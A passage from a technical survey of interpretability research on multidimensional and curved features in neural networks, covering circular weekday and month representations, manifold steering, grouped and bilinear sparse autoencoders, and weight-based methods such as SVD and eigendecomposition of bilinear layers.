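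They traced the addition to MLPs at the last word of the prompt, and in Mistral they found another circle there that represents the answer. Circular inputs and outputs are compatible with both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, so this does not show which one the MLPs use.

Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral, and found no other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features in Mistral. They do not know whether such features are rare or have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed them. They also point out that their definition is statistical and not based on interventions. A feature can therefore meet the definition even if the model never uses it as a unit. They considered a definition based on interventions, in which replacing a subspace must change the output as if the whole activation had changed, but it requires a chosen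 set of prompts and so cannot guide an open search.

### Is a circle non-linear?

An earlier version of this work started an argument about whether circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the hypothesis had mixed up the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. A circle contradicts only the first claim, because it can still be added to other features and each of its points can be scaled along a ray from the centre.

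Engels and colleagues agree. They call their circles linear because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. GPT-2's weekday circle also fits Olah's account, because its radius grows with the feature's strength, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

The distinction matters because most interpretability methods depend on addition. If features add up, researchers can still split an activation into parts, read a part with an inner product, and ask which weights read it. Olah thinks these methods would need little change for circles, but that if addition failed, even how to think about weights would be an open question again. A test for "Tuesday" works in either case, since Tuesday is one ray. The unit of explanation changes, though, because a circle contains infinitely many rays, none of them special, and a list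 of single directions gives an arbitrary sample of them.

To distinguish a circular feature from a set of one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, Olah suggests looking for continuity, for instance whether the model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test in Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representations of the early phrases shifted towards the previous day, and those of the late phrases towards the next. This favours a continuous feature, though it doesn't show that the model uses the positions in between.

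### Shapes predicted in advance

Researchers found the circles in language models first and explained them afterwards. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) instead trained small transformers on data whose ideal representation they could calculate beforehand.

The data came from five parallel random processes. Each process had a hidden state that changed over time and emitted a symbol at each step, and each combination of five symbols became one of 432 tokens. The transformer received only the tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combined five symbols. To predict the next token well, it needs to track the probability of each hidden state. A process with three states has three probabilities that sum to 1, so their possible values fill part of a triangle, which is two-dimensional. Two of the five processes were of a more general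 kind but also needed two dimensions.

A network that tracks the five processes separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Shai and colleagues calculated that 95% of the activation variance should fit in 10 dimensions in the first case and 135 in the second. In the trained transformer, it fit in 11. The five subspaces were nearly perpendicular, since their individual dimensions summed to 14 and together they spanned 12.

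The main model had 120 dimensions, too few for the larger representation, but models with 480 gave similar results. Shai and colleagues also replaced some tokens at random, which ties the processes together, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks still compressed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later expanded if there was enough noise.

This supports the multidimensional version of superposition in one respect, because the activations were a sum of planes rather than of unrelated directions. Within each plane, contexts that lead to similar predictions lie close together, so the overlap between directions is not a side effect of crowding, and a sparse autoencoder that treats it as interference would misdescribe them. The evidence comes only from small models and artificial data. It concerns where the activations lie, and Shai and colleagues'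 main tests did not alter the planes to see whether the predictions changed.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire made such changes in a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities.

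They then moved the activation from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Moving in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to words that were not days. This is partly because, on a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies at only 22% of the radius, so the signal for any day is weak there.

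The table compares the two routes. The first two columns give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The next two show how far the outputs deviated from that curve during steering, where lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight | Straying, curve | Straying, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
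| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of the curve's advantage comes from how it is constructed. It passes through the average activation for Tuesday, so the model is expected to answer "Tuesday" there, while the straight line passes through none of the averages between its endpoints. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the model's 32 layers, where the activations already largely determine the answer.

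A reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues ignored the activation curve and searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The path they found resembled the activation curve, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for days, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. Straight lines reached 0.23 to 0.42. The search was limited to 32 of the principal components used to fit the activation curve, which made a match somewhat easier.

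The approach also works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of words that followed a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and the activations formed a curved sheet with the grid laid out on it. Moving along one axis of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering in a straight line when a model represents a normal distribution. Moving the mean from 300 to 500 this way also made the distribution much wider, while following the curve kept its width about the same.

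Wurgaft and colleagues show that the straight line between two points of a feature can pass through activations that the model never produces. They present their results as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, but Olah's version of the hypothesis allows for such lines. It requires whole features to add together, but it doesn't require every point between two days to represent a day.

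## Finding subspaces and curved surfaces without labels

Wurgaft and colleagues drew a curve through the days of the week by choosing the days in advance and averaging the activations for each one. This method only works for concepts a researcher already has in mind. Engels and colleagues grouped an autoencoder's directions without labels, but found few clear shapes. Later researchers looked for better grouping rules and trained models that use a subspace or a surface as the basic unit from the start.

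### Activations as sums of surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each point lies on its own manifold, and only a few of the many manifolds contribute to any one activation. For a sentence about a warm Tuesday in 1987, the sum might contain a point on a weekday circle, a point on a temperature curve and a point on a curve of years. If every manifold is a single ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis.

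A circle and a helix are both one-dimensional curves, but a circle spans two dimensions and a helix three. In the best case, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a sparse autoencoder represents every point on a manifold with the same small group of directions, using no more directions than the number of dimensions the manifold spans. For a helix, it would use three directions, and their strengths would trace the curve.

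The alternative is tiling, in which each direction detects part of the manifold. In shattering, the clean form of tiling, each direction covers its own short stretch, as when every weekday has a separate direction. In dilution, many overlapping directions are active at each point, the set of active directions changes along the manifold, and no small group of directions can reconstruct the whole manifold.

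Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold that takes up k dimensions if k of the dictionary's directions span those dimensions, no two directions in the dictionary overlap by 1/(2k − 1) or more, and the reconstruction error is small. The overlap limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. The proof assumes an ideal search for the strengths of the directions, which can be negative. A real encoder with a ReLU can't produce negative strengths, so two perpendicular directions reach only a quarter of a circle around the origin, and covering the whole circle takes at least three directions.

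For a test with known answers, they made six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They placed the 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They then trained autoencoders with 512 directions, varying the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. When very few directions were active, unrelated manifolds shared them. When many were active, redundant directions fired at every point, which is called dilution. The capture score peaked at about four active directions. The groups were easiest to tell apart at 8 to 16 active directions, which is closer to the 10.5 that four of these shapes need on average.

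They also trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than about 85% of the variance. For known manifolds such as colours, temperatures and dates, they added directions one at a time, starting with the most useful. The share of the manifold explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions the manifold takes up before levelling off, so the autoencoders were diluting the manifolds. On the curve of years, most autoencoders had some directions that responded to the last digit of the year and others that carried information about the decade. Examining one of these directions alone would reveal no sign of a curve.

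Individual directions matched poorly between autoencoders, but different autoencoders gave very similar coordinates to the same manifold. This may partly explain why training runs disagree, because two runs can cover one surface with different patches.

### Which directions belong together

Recovering a diluted manifold requires finding all of its directions. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues explain why this can fail. Under capture, the directions that span a plane may be perpendicular, so their similarity is zero. Under tiling, detectors for distant parts of the same manifold can point in almost opposite directions, as those for Monday and Thursday do on a circle.

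They instead look at which directions are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each direction i gets a value sᵢ of +1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. The probability of a whole pattern is

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

Here hᵢ accounts for how often direction i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the link between directions i and j. With only two directions, J is a quarter of the logarithm of

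p(both) · p(neither) / ( p(only i) · p(only j) )

Suppose two directions are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, both are active on 1% of inputs and J is 0. If both are active on 5%, J is 0.71, and if both are active on only 0.1%, J is −0.63. Capture produces positive links, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups directions with strong links of either sign.

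With more than two directions, J measures the link between two of them after accounting for the rest. If two directions are each linked to a third but not to each other, they would often be active together, but the J between them would be zero.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five grouping rules on nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one direction is active when another is, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation of strengths did not separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the nine directions. When they applied the Ising method to a whole autoencoder, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. They also found a group they had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific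 measurement is.

They call grouping after training a workaround, because directions that respond to several things blur the links. Separate concepts that often occur together cause a further problem, because they can have a strong direct link. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) measured this effect on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them curved. It scored how much of each feature the best-matching group rebuilt, where 1 is perfect. Single directions scored 0.36. A grouping rule that, like the Ising model, discounts indirect links scored 0.65 when the features were independent and 0.59 when they tended to occur together. Another rule's score fell from 0.60 to 0.41 between the same two conditions.

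### Switching on whole subspaces

These problems do not arise if the directions are already grouped when training starts. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. For each activation, its models keep the k blocks whose vectors of strengths have the largest norms and set the others to zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Within an active block, each strength can take any value, positive or negative. The norm shows how strongly a concept is present, and the individual strengths show where on the concept's surface the activation lies.

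Fel and colleagues argue for blocks partly because they can describe an activation in fewer bits. Stating which 30 of 3,000 single directions are active takes about 239 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 1,000 blocks of three, stating which 10 blocks are active takes 78 bits. On the image model DINOv3, the full description, which also includes the strengths, the remaining error and the dictionary, was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

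On artificial data, the best block for each manifold recovered 93–97% of its variance, while the best direction of an ordinary autoencoder recovered 53%. In InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles, a single block responded to curves at every angle. This suggests that each of those neurons responds to part of one continuous manifold.

Jerpelea and Ananthram's results on artificial data were less favourable. The blocks scored 0.77, better than any grouping done after training, and kept this score when features tended to occur together. Across ten training runs, however, some shapes were sometimes split between two blocks, each covering a roughly perpendicular part, even with exactly as many blocks as features. A new rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.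 A block that was too large sometimes absorbed up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) responds to the splitting problem by guiding the groups with annotated objects, so it needs labels.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the idea to language models. They show why splitting is hard to avoid with single directions. Suppose a feature is a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder may use only one direction at a time, with either sign. It needs 16 directions to reconstruct every point to within 0.1, and 158 to within 0.01. If it can use two directions together, two are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Engels and colleagues saw that the sparsity penalty favors extra directions for circles, and Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this extends to features with more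 dimensions.

Their method minimises

average of ‖h − Da(h)‖² + λ Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where a(h) keeps only the groups with the longest lists of strengths. Eₖ is the part of the encoder that reads group k, and Dₖ is the part of the dictionary that writes it. The penalty ‖·‖∗ adds up how much the group's map stretches each of its perpendicular directions, so it shrinks dimensions that contribute little.

They compared this with three kinds of ordinary autoencoder on GPT-2 Small. Every model had 24,576 directions, with about 120 active per token. In their model, the directions formed 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The table gives averages over three training runs, and the last column gives the best ordinary autoencoder's result on each measure.

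| Measure | Groups | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Model's predictive quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Main first-letter feature fails and another replaces it | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Share of a concept family's signal carried by other units | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling which family member is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions in predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

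The second and third rows measure feature absorption, so lower is better. The concept families include weekdays, months and countries. The groups kept each family together much better, but reconstruction was slightly worse, and a short description predicted their behaviour less well. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each kind in its own part of a six-dimensional space. This could be one feature or four, and the method cannot settle which because the researchers fix the group width in advance. The penalty only partly corrects for this choice. On artificial data, groups matched to one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it.

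### Regions with their own subspaces

A mixture of local subspaces assigns each activation to a region that has a few directions of its own. Shafran and colleagues used this method to find such regions in Llama and Gemma. They chose it because earlier studies had found that activations span many directions across the whole space but vary in only a few within any one neighbourhood.

Their method learns the regions and their directions together, by choosing the centres, directions and noise levels that make the observed activations most probable. They describe an activation as the centre of its region plus an offset within it. In a test on 50 activations, interpretable parts made up 96% of the combined length of the centres and offsets, compared with 29% for the active directions of a sparse autoencoder. However, people judged the offsets by whether they placed an activation among similar ones,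 while a language model judged the autoencoder directions by whether their existing descriptions fitted the text.

When Bhalla and colleagues trained such a mixture on layer 19 of Llama, it explained only about 55% of the variance. Fel and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the assumption that each activation comes from one region, which also weakens Black and colleagues' clusters. Under this assumption, representing weekdays and months together could take 84 regions, one for each pair. On Fel and colleagues' artificial data, the mixture scored 0.38, but the score rose to 0.88 when they kept the learned subspaces and added the subspaces' contributions instead of averaging them.

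### Units that describe curved surfaces

Blocks and regions are flat, even when the activations inside them form a curve. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units that are themselves curved. Each unit computes

z = xᵀWx

which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates. In a plane, if W is the identity matrix, z is x₁² + x₂². This equals 1 at every point of a circle of radius 1, so one unit can recognise the whole circle. A unit that reads a single direction cannot do this, because its reading falls from 1 to −1 halfway round. Other choices of W give ellipses and hyperbolas, and the corresponding surfaces in higher dimensions.

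The autoencoder reconstructs the matrix of all products xᵢxⱼ instead of the activation itself. A penalty encourages each unit's values to cluster around a single level, so that only a few inputs stand out. Dooms and colleagues tried three versions. In the atomic version, each unit squares the activation's projection onto one direction. In the composite version, a unit can add or subtract a few such squares, and in the quadratic version it can combine any number of them.

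On Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. Five dimensions described most composite units, and some of these units had a clear internal order. One placed uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separated uses of "in" by whether a time or a place came next. The quadratic units spread over nearly all dimensions, so their shapes were harder to read despite the lower error.

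Working with products also prevents the autoencoder from telling an activation x from its opposite −x, because both give the same table. Runs that differed only in penalty strength agreed on 15–50% of their individual units, but the subspaces that the units covered together agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to ask which set of units is the true one.

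### Splitting a layer by role

A layer's representation space can also be divided into a few large subspaces, each with a different role. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this for GPT-2 Small without labels. One of the subspaces usually grouped activations by the current word. When the word was fairly rare and had appeared before, the subspace instead grouped activations for different words together, which suggests that it also encodes repetition.

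Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ask how much one must transform a layer's activations to separate two jobs. They multiply the activations by a matrix Q and divide the result into a block for each job and a block for everything else. Q may be a permutation, which only reorders the neurons, an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates the space, or an invertible matrix, which can stretch and skew the space within a limit. The method does use labels, since Q is trained on known tasks or on pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another, such as the same scene in two artistic styles.

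In recurrent networks, which pass information through loops and so are not feed-forward, researchers removed each block and checked whether only the matching task suffered. In networks with the smooth tanh activation, the separation score was 0.08 for the best reordering of neurons, 0.37 for a rotation and 0.47 for an invertible matrix. Most neurons contributed similarly to both tasks, but the tasks could still be separated into different subspaces.

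For image and language models, Saha and colleagues tested which inputs lie close together in each block. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with reordering. They call these results ablations in the abstract, but the experiments on image and language models measured only similarity, and they leave the behavioural test for later.

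When two subspaces are not at right angles, measuring each one separately counts the overlap twice. In the earlier two-neuron example, concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has (0.6, 0.8), so with both at strength 1 the activation is (1.6, 0.8). Ordinary perpendicular projection gives 1.6 for each concept. An oblique projection onto A moves the activation parallel to B until it reaches A's line, which cancels B's contribution and gives the correct value of 1. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses oblique projections to divide a network's prediction into one function per input variable plus a remainder for interactions. On artificial data with known functions, the method scored 0.989 for recovering those functions, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, a standard method for scoring the importance of inputs.

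### A surface can pass through any data

Any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface, so finding one proves little. In a layer with 1,024 dimensions, one of Dooms and colleagues' unrestricted units has 524,800 adjustable numbers, enough for its surface to pass through almost any 524,800 points. They therefore limit how many squares a composite unit can combine. This limit makes the shapes readable, but it also causes part of their simplicity.

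Reconstruction error cannot show which limit is right. Fel and colleagues found that it always fell with more blocks, larger blocks or more active blocks, so they compared methods by description length, which discourages needless flexibility. But a short description of the activations can still miss what the network uses. For example, *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that removing the variation along the two directions that carry 90% of the variance did not harm GPT-2 small's predictions. Keeping only 32 directions that carry 99% of the variance ruined its predictions of content words, but not of function words.

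The order of the points around a circle is better evidence than the circular shape, because a closed curve can join the average activations for the seven days wherever they lie. Seven points can sit around a circle in 360 different orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so a random arrangement would match the calendar once in 360 times. For the twelve months, the chance is about one in 20 million, and one of Dalili and Mahdavi's groups in Mistral 7B has all twelve in calendar order. This check needs a known order, so it cannot confirm a new discovery such as the group for measurement uncertainty. Calendar order could also reflect how words occur together in text, without the network using it.

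Only interventions can test whether the network uses a surface. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama along curves for temperature, colour and other concepts, and its word choices changed smoothly. But they used labels to construct these curves, and they did not report steering along the groups found by the Ising model. Dooms and colleagues ran no interventions.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested groups that their method had learned without labels, although they used month and weekday names to choose which groups to test. In Mistral, when a prompt called for a month, removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the weekday group's subspace lowered the probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. In other prompts, adding a vector from the matching group raised these probabilities from about 5% to about 80%, while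 random vectors and vectors from the other concept's group never raised them above 12%. These results show that the subspaces affect the model's predictions, but not that the model uses the rings inside them. Dalili and Mahdavi also moved activations around rings of days and months, and the predictions changed accordingly, but those rings came from principal components of labelled examples.

Shafran and colleagues tested their regions on a benchmark that replaces part of an activation and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. When the task was to identify a city's continent, their method scored 85.7% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 71.7% for a sparse autoencoder and 84.2% for the best supervised method. On the multiple-choice task described earlier, their method scored 80.2%, compared with 64.9% for the sparse autoencoder and 92.0% for the best supervised method. The regions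 came from unlabelled activations, but the benchmark uses labelled examples to select the relevant parts.

Jerpelea and Ananthram removed and inserted blocks in two image models and report that this changed the features those blocks represented. Most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove many at once to see the effect. Fel and colleagues came closest to testing a surface that nobody had specified in advance. They used their block method to find manifolds in the image generator SDXL, then changed the generated pictures by moving activations along them.

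## Reading weight matrices through singular vectors and eigenvectors

Methods based on activations can miss anything that their example inputs do not trigger. The weights are the same for every input, and singular value decomposition and eigendecomposition can split them into simpler pieces without any data.

### A matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as

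M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term σuvᵀ in the singular value decomposition of M is a rank-one matrix that takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by the strength σ, and outputs the result along u. Every u and v has length one, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first v is the direction that M stretches most, and each later v is the most stretched direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The u directions are also perpendicular to each other. The sum of the first k terms is the closest rank-k approximation to M.

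The earlier split of the small network's W₁ into a difference-reading piece and a sum-reading piece is the SVD of W₁. Of all inputs of length 1, W₁ stretches (0.71, −0.71) the most, to (1.41, −1.41, 0), which has length 2, so the difference-reading piece has strength 2. The sum-reading piece turns (0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0, 1.41), so its strength is 1.41.

This split happened to be sensible, but SVD's directions must be perpendicular, and those of concepts often aren't. Suppose one neuron reads concept A along (1, 0) and another reads concept B along (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier two-neuron example. The strongest piece, with strength 1.26, reads (2, 1) and writes equally to both neurons. The other, with strength 0.63, reads (1, −2) and writes to them with opposite signs. These are the same sum and difference that principal component analysis found, and neither matches A or B. SVD also shares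 a second limit with principal component analysis, which is that it gives too few pieces when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Second, SVD describes one matrix, while an MLP has a nonlinear step between two. Decomposing the product of the two matrices would ignore that step. In the small network, the product W₂W₁ is (2, 2), so it depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂. With the biases included, it gives 2 for both (3, 1) and (2, 2). The network's actual outputs are 4 and 2, because they also depend on the difference between the inputs, which cancels out in the product.

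### Naming the directions in CLIP

The second limit does not apply to the part of an attention head that carries information from one position to another. Once the head has computed how much to attend to each position, it multiplies the activations there by a single value-output matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD to these matrices in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. The paper studied the last four of the image encoder's 24 layers, each of which has 16 heads with 64 singular vectors per head.

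Since CLIP can also embed phrases, one can label a direction with the phrases whose embeddings are closest to it. This works badly when no phrase fits. For example, a direction for red apples might be labeled "apple" or "red", whichever is closer. Gentile and colleagues therefore approximate each direction by a sum of a few phrase embeddings with positive weights. They add one phrase at a time, choosing one that accounts for part of what is still unexplained and resembles the phrases already chosen. The phrases for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Those for another included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

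Even 50 phrases could not rebuild every direction exactly. But CLIP classified images almost as accurately when the last layer's directions were replaced with the rebuilt versions, so the missing part mattered little on those tests.

Gentile and colleagues also edited the model for the Waterbirds test, which shows birds in front of the wrong kind of background to mislead classifiers that rely on scenery. A language model picked out the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds, and the researchers set the strengths of those vectors to zero.

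| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the labels for backgrounds are right. The other edits had much smaller effects. Strengthening the vectors relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three sets of images. Suppressing vectors related to unsafe content barely changed how often an unsafe caption retrieved the matching safe image (29.3% before, 29.5% after), while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

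SVD can also show what further training changes. Gentile and colleagues trained CLIP on a set of flower photographs and decomposed the difference between the new and old weights. The original singular vectors barely changed, while the strongest directions in the difference matched phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". Gentile and colleagues left CLIP's MLPs to future work.

### Reading neurons in the model's vocabulary

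A language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which researchers can use in place of phrase embeddings like CLIP's. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its final activation with that token's vector. In vocabulary projection, researchers apply the same step to a weight vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. This works best in later layers, where activations are closest in form to the final activation.

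The top tokens of a single neuron are often a mixture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the mixture using a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how much a set of scores is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean)/standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and about 995 if one token in a thousand scores 1 and the rest score 0. Neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept tended to have high excess kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron ranked above 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

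Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and turns it towards a direction v whose token scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from w. It then hides the tokens that stood out before starting again from w, because without this step the searches kept finding nearly the same direction. They repeat the search 50 times and call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

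The tests covered 100 random neurons in each of four layers. In the first test, a language model described each channel and wrote 40 examples that fit the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the examples that fit. In the second test, a language model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five. The comparison method split each neuron's weights using the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Those directions were described in two ways, and the table gives the better result.

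| Model and layer | Passed, channels | Passed, autoencoder | Matched, channels | Matched, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 60% | 49% |

Random descriptions passed the first test 17–25% of the time and the second 20%. Plain vocabulary projection did worse. On a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues took each neuron's top 50 tokens as its first channel, the next 50 as its second, and so on. Only 10% passed the first test and 4% the second.

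Avrahamy and colleagues checked whether channels merely reorder the tokens that a neuron already favours. In Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the neuron's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They present this as evidence that channels reveal hidden tokens. But random tokens would have a median rank of 128,000, which suggests that the neuron's own weights hardly favour most of these tokens. Showing that a channel belongs to its neuron therefore requires evidence from the neuron's behaviour.

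Removing a channel from a neuron's weights pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on the examples assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each example had been assigned to the channel that matched it most strongly, so removing that channel was likely to have the largest effect anyway. The two tests in the table are more independent, though the descriptions drew on texts that activate each channel as well as on its tokens. Labeling the channels therefore requires data, even though finding them does not.

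The method can only find concepts that correspond to words. Avrahamy and colleagues say it cannot explain neurons that instead adjust the model's confidence or track position in the text.

The channels also show how the gated neurons in modern models work. Such a neuron takes two readings of its input, passes one of them, the gate, through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma is positive on code that compares numbers and negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate has channels for both "negative" and "until", so it opens in both cases, and the other reading determines the sign of the neuron's activation.

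### Dropping the nonlinear function

If the gate's nonlinear function is removed, each neuron simply multiplies two readings of the input. The result is a bilinear layer,

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A further matrix then combines the neurons into outputs, as in an ordinary MLP. The layer is still nonlinear, because doubling the input quadruples the output, but linear algebra can now describe it completely.

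A neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, and adding several neurons together gives another. Any output of the layer can therefore be written as

xᵀQx

where the matrix Q holds one coefficient for each pair of inputs. This is the form that each unit of a bilinear autoencoder uses, but here Q comes from the weights of the network itself.

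The entries Q₁₂ and Q₂₁ both multiply x₁x₂, so only their sum affects the output. One can replace each of them with their average, and do the same for every other pair, without changing anything. The resulting matrix is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The factor for each one is its eigenvalue λ. With eigenvectors of length one, the output is exactly

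xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

Each term squares the input's component along one eigenvector and multiplies the result by the corresponding eigenvalue. No term involves two different eigenvectors, so their contributions add up.

The simplest example is a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂. Its Q has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. After averaging, both off-diagonal entries are ½. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so these two directions are eigenvectors with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Scaling them to length one gives

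x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At (3, 1), this is 4 − 1 = 3. The same identity lets squaring neurons multiply sines and cosines to add angles on a circle.

This removes the second limit of SVD because the sum includes the layer's nonlinear step. The first limit remains because the eigenvectors for any one output are still perpendicular.

### Digits and a hidden rule

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one bilinear layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit's score has its own Q, so each digit has its own eigenvectors, which can be displayed as images. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two detected the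 lower part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues responded to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right.

When Pearce and colleagues trained the network several times from different starting points, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. The features that sparse autoencoders learn often differ much more between runs, though recognising digits is a much simpler task. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

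In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors also put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used these weights alone to design faint patterns confined to pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding such a pattern to an image made the network misread it as a chosen digit more often than adding shuffled versions of the pattern did. A method based on activations for ordinary images would probably have missed this flaw, because those images almost never activate these pixels.

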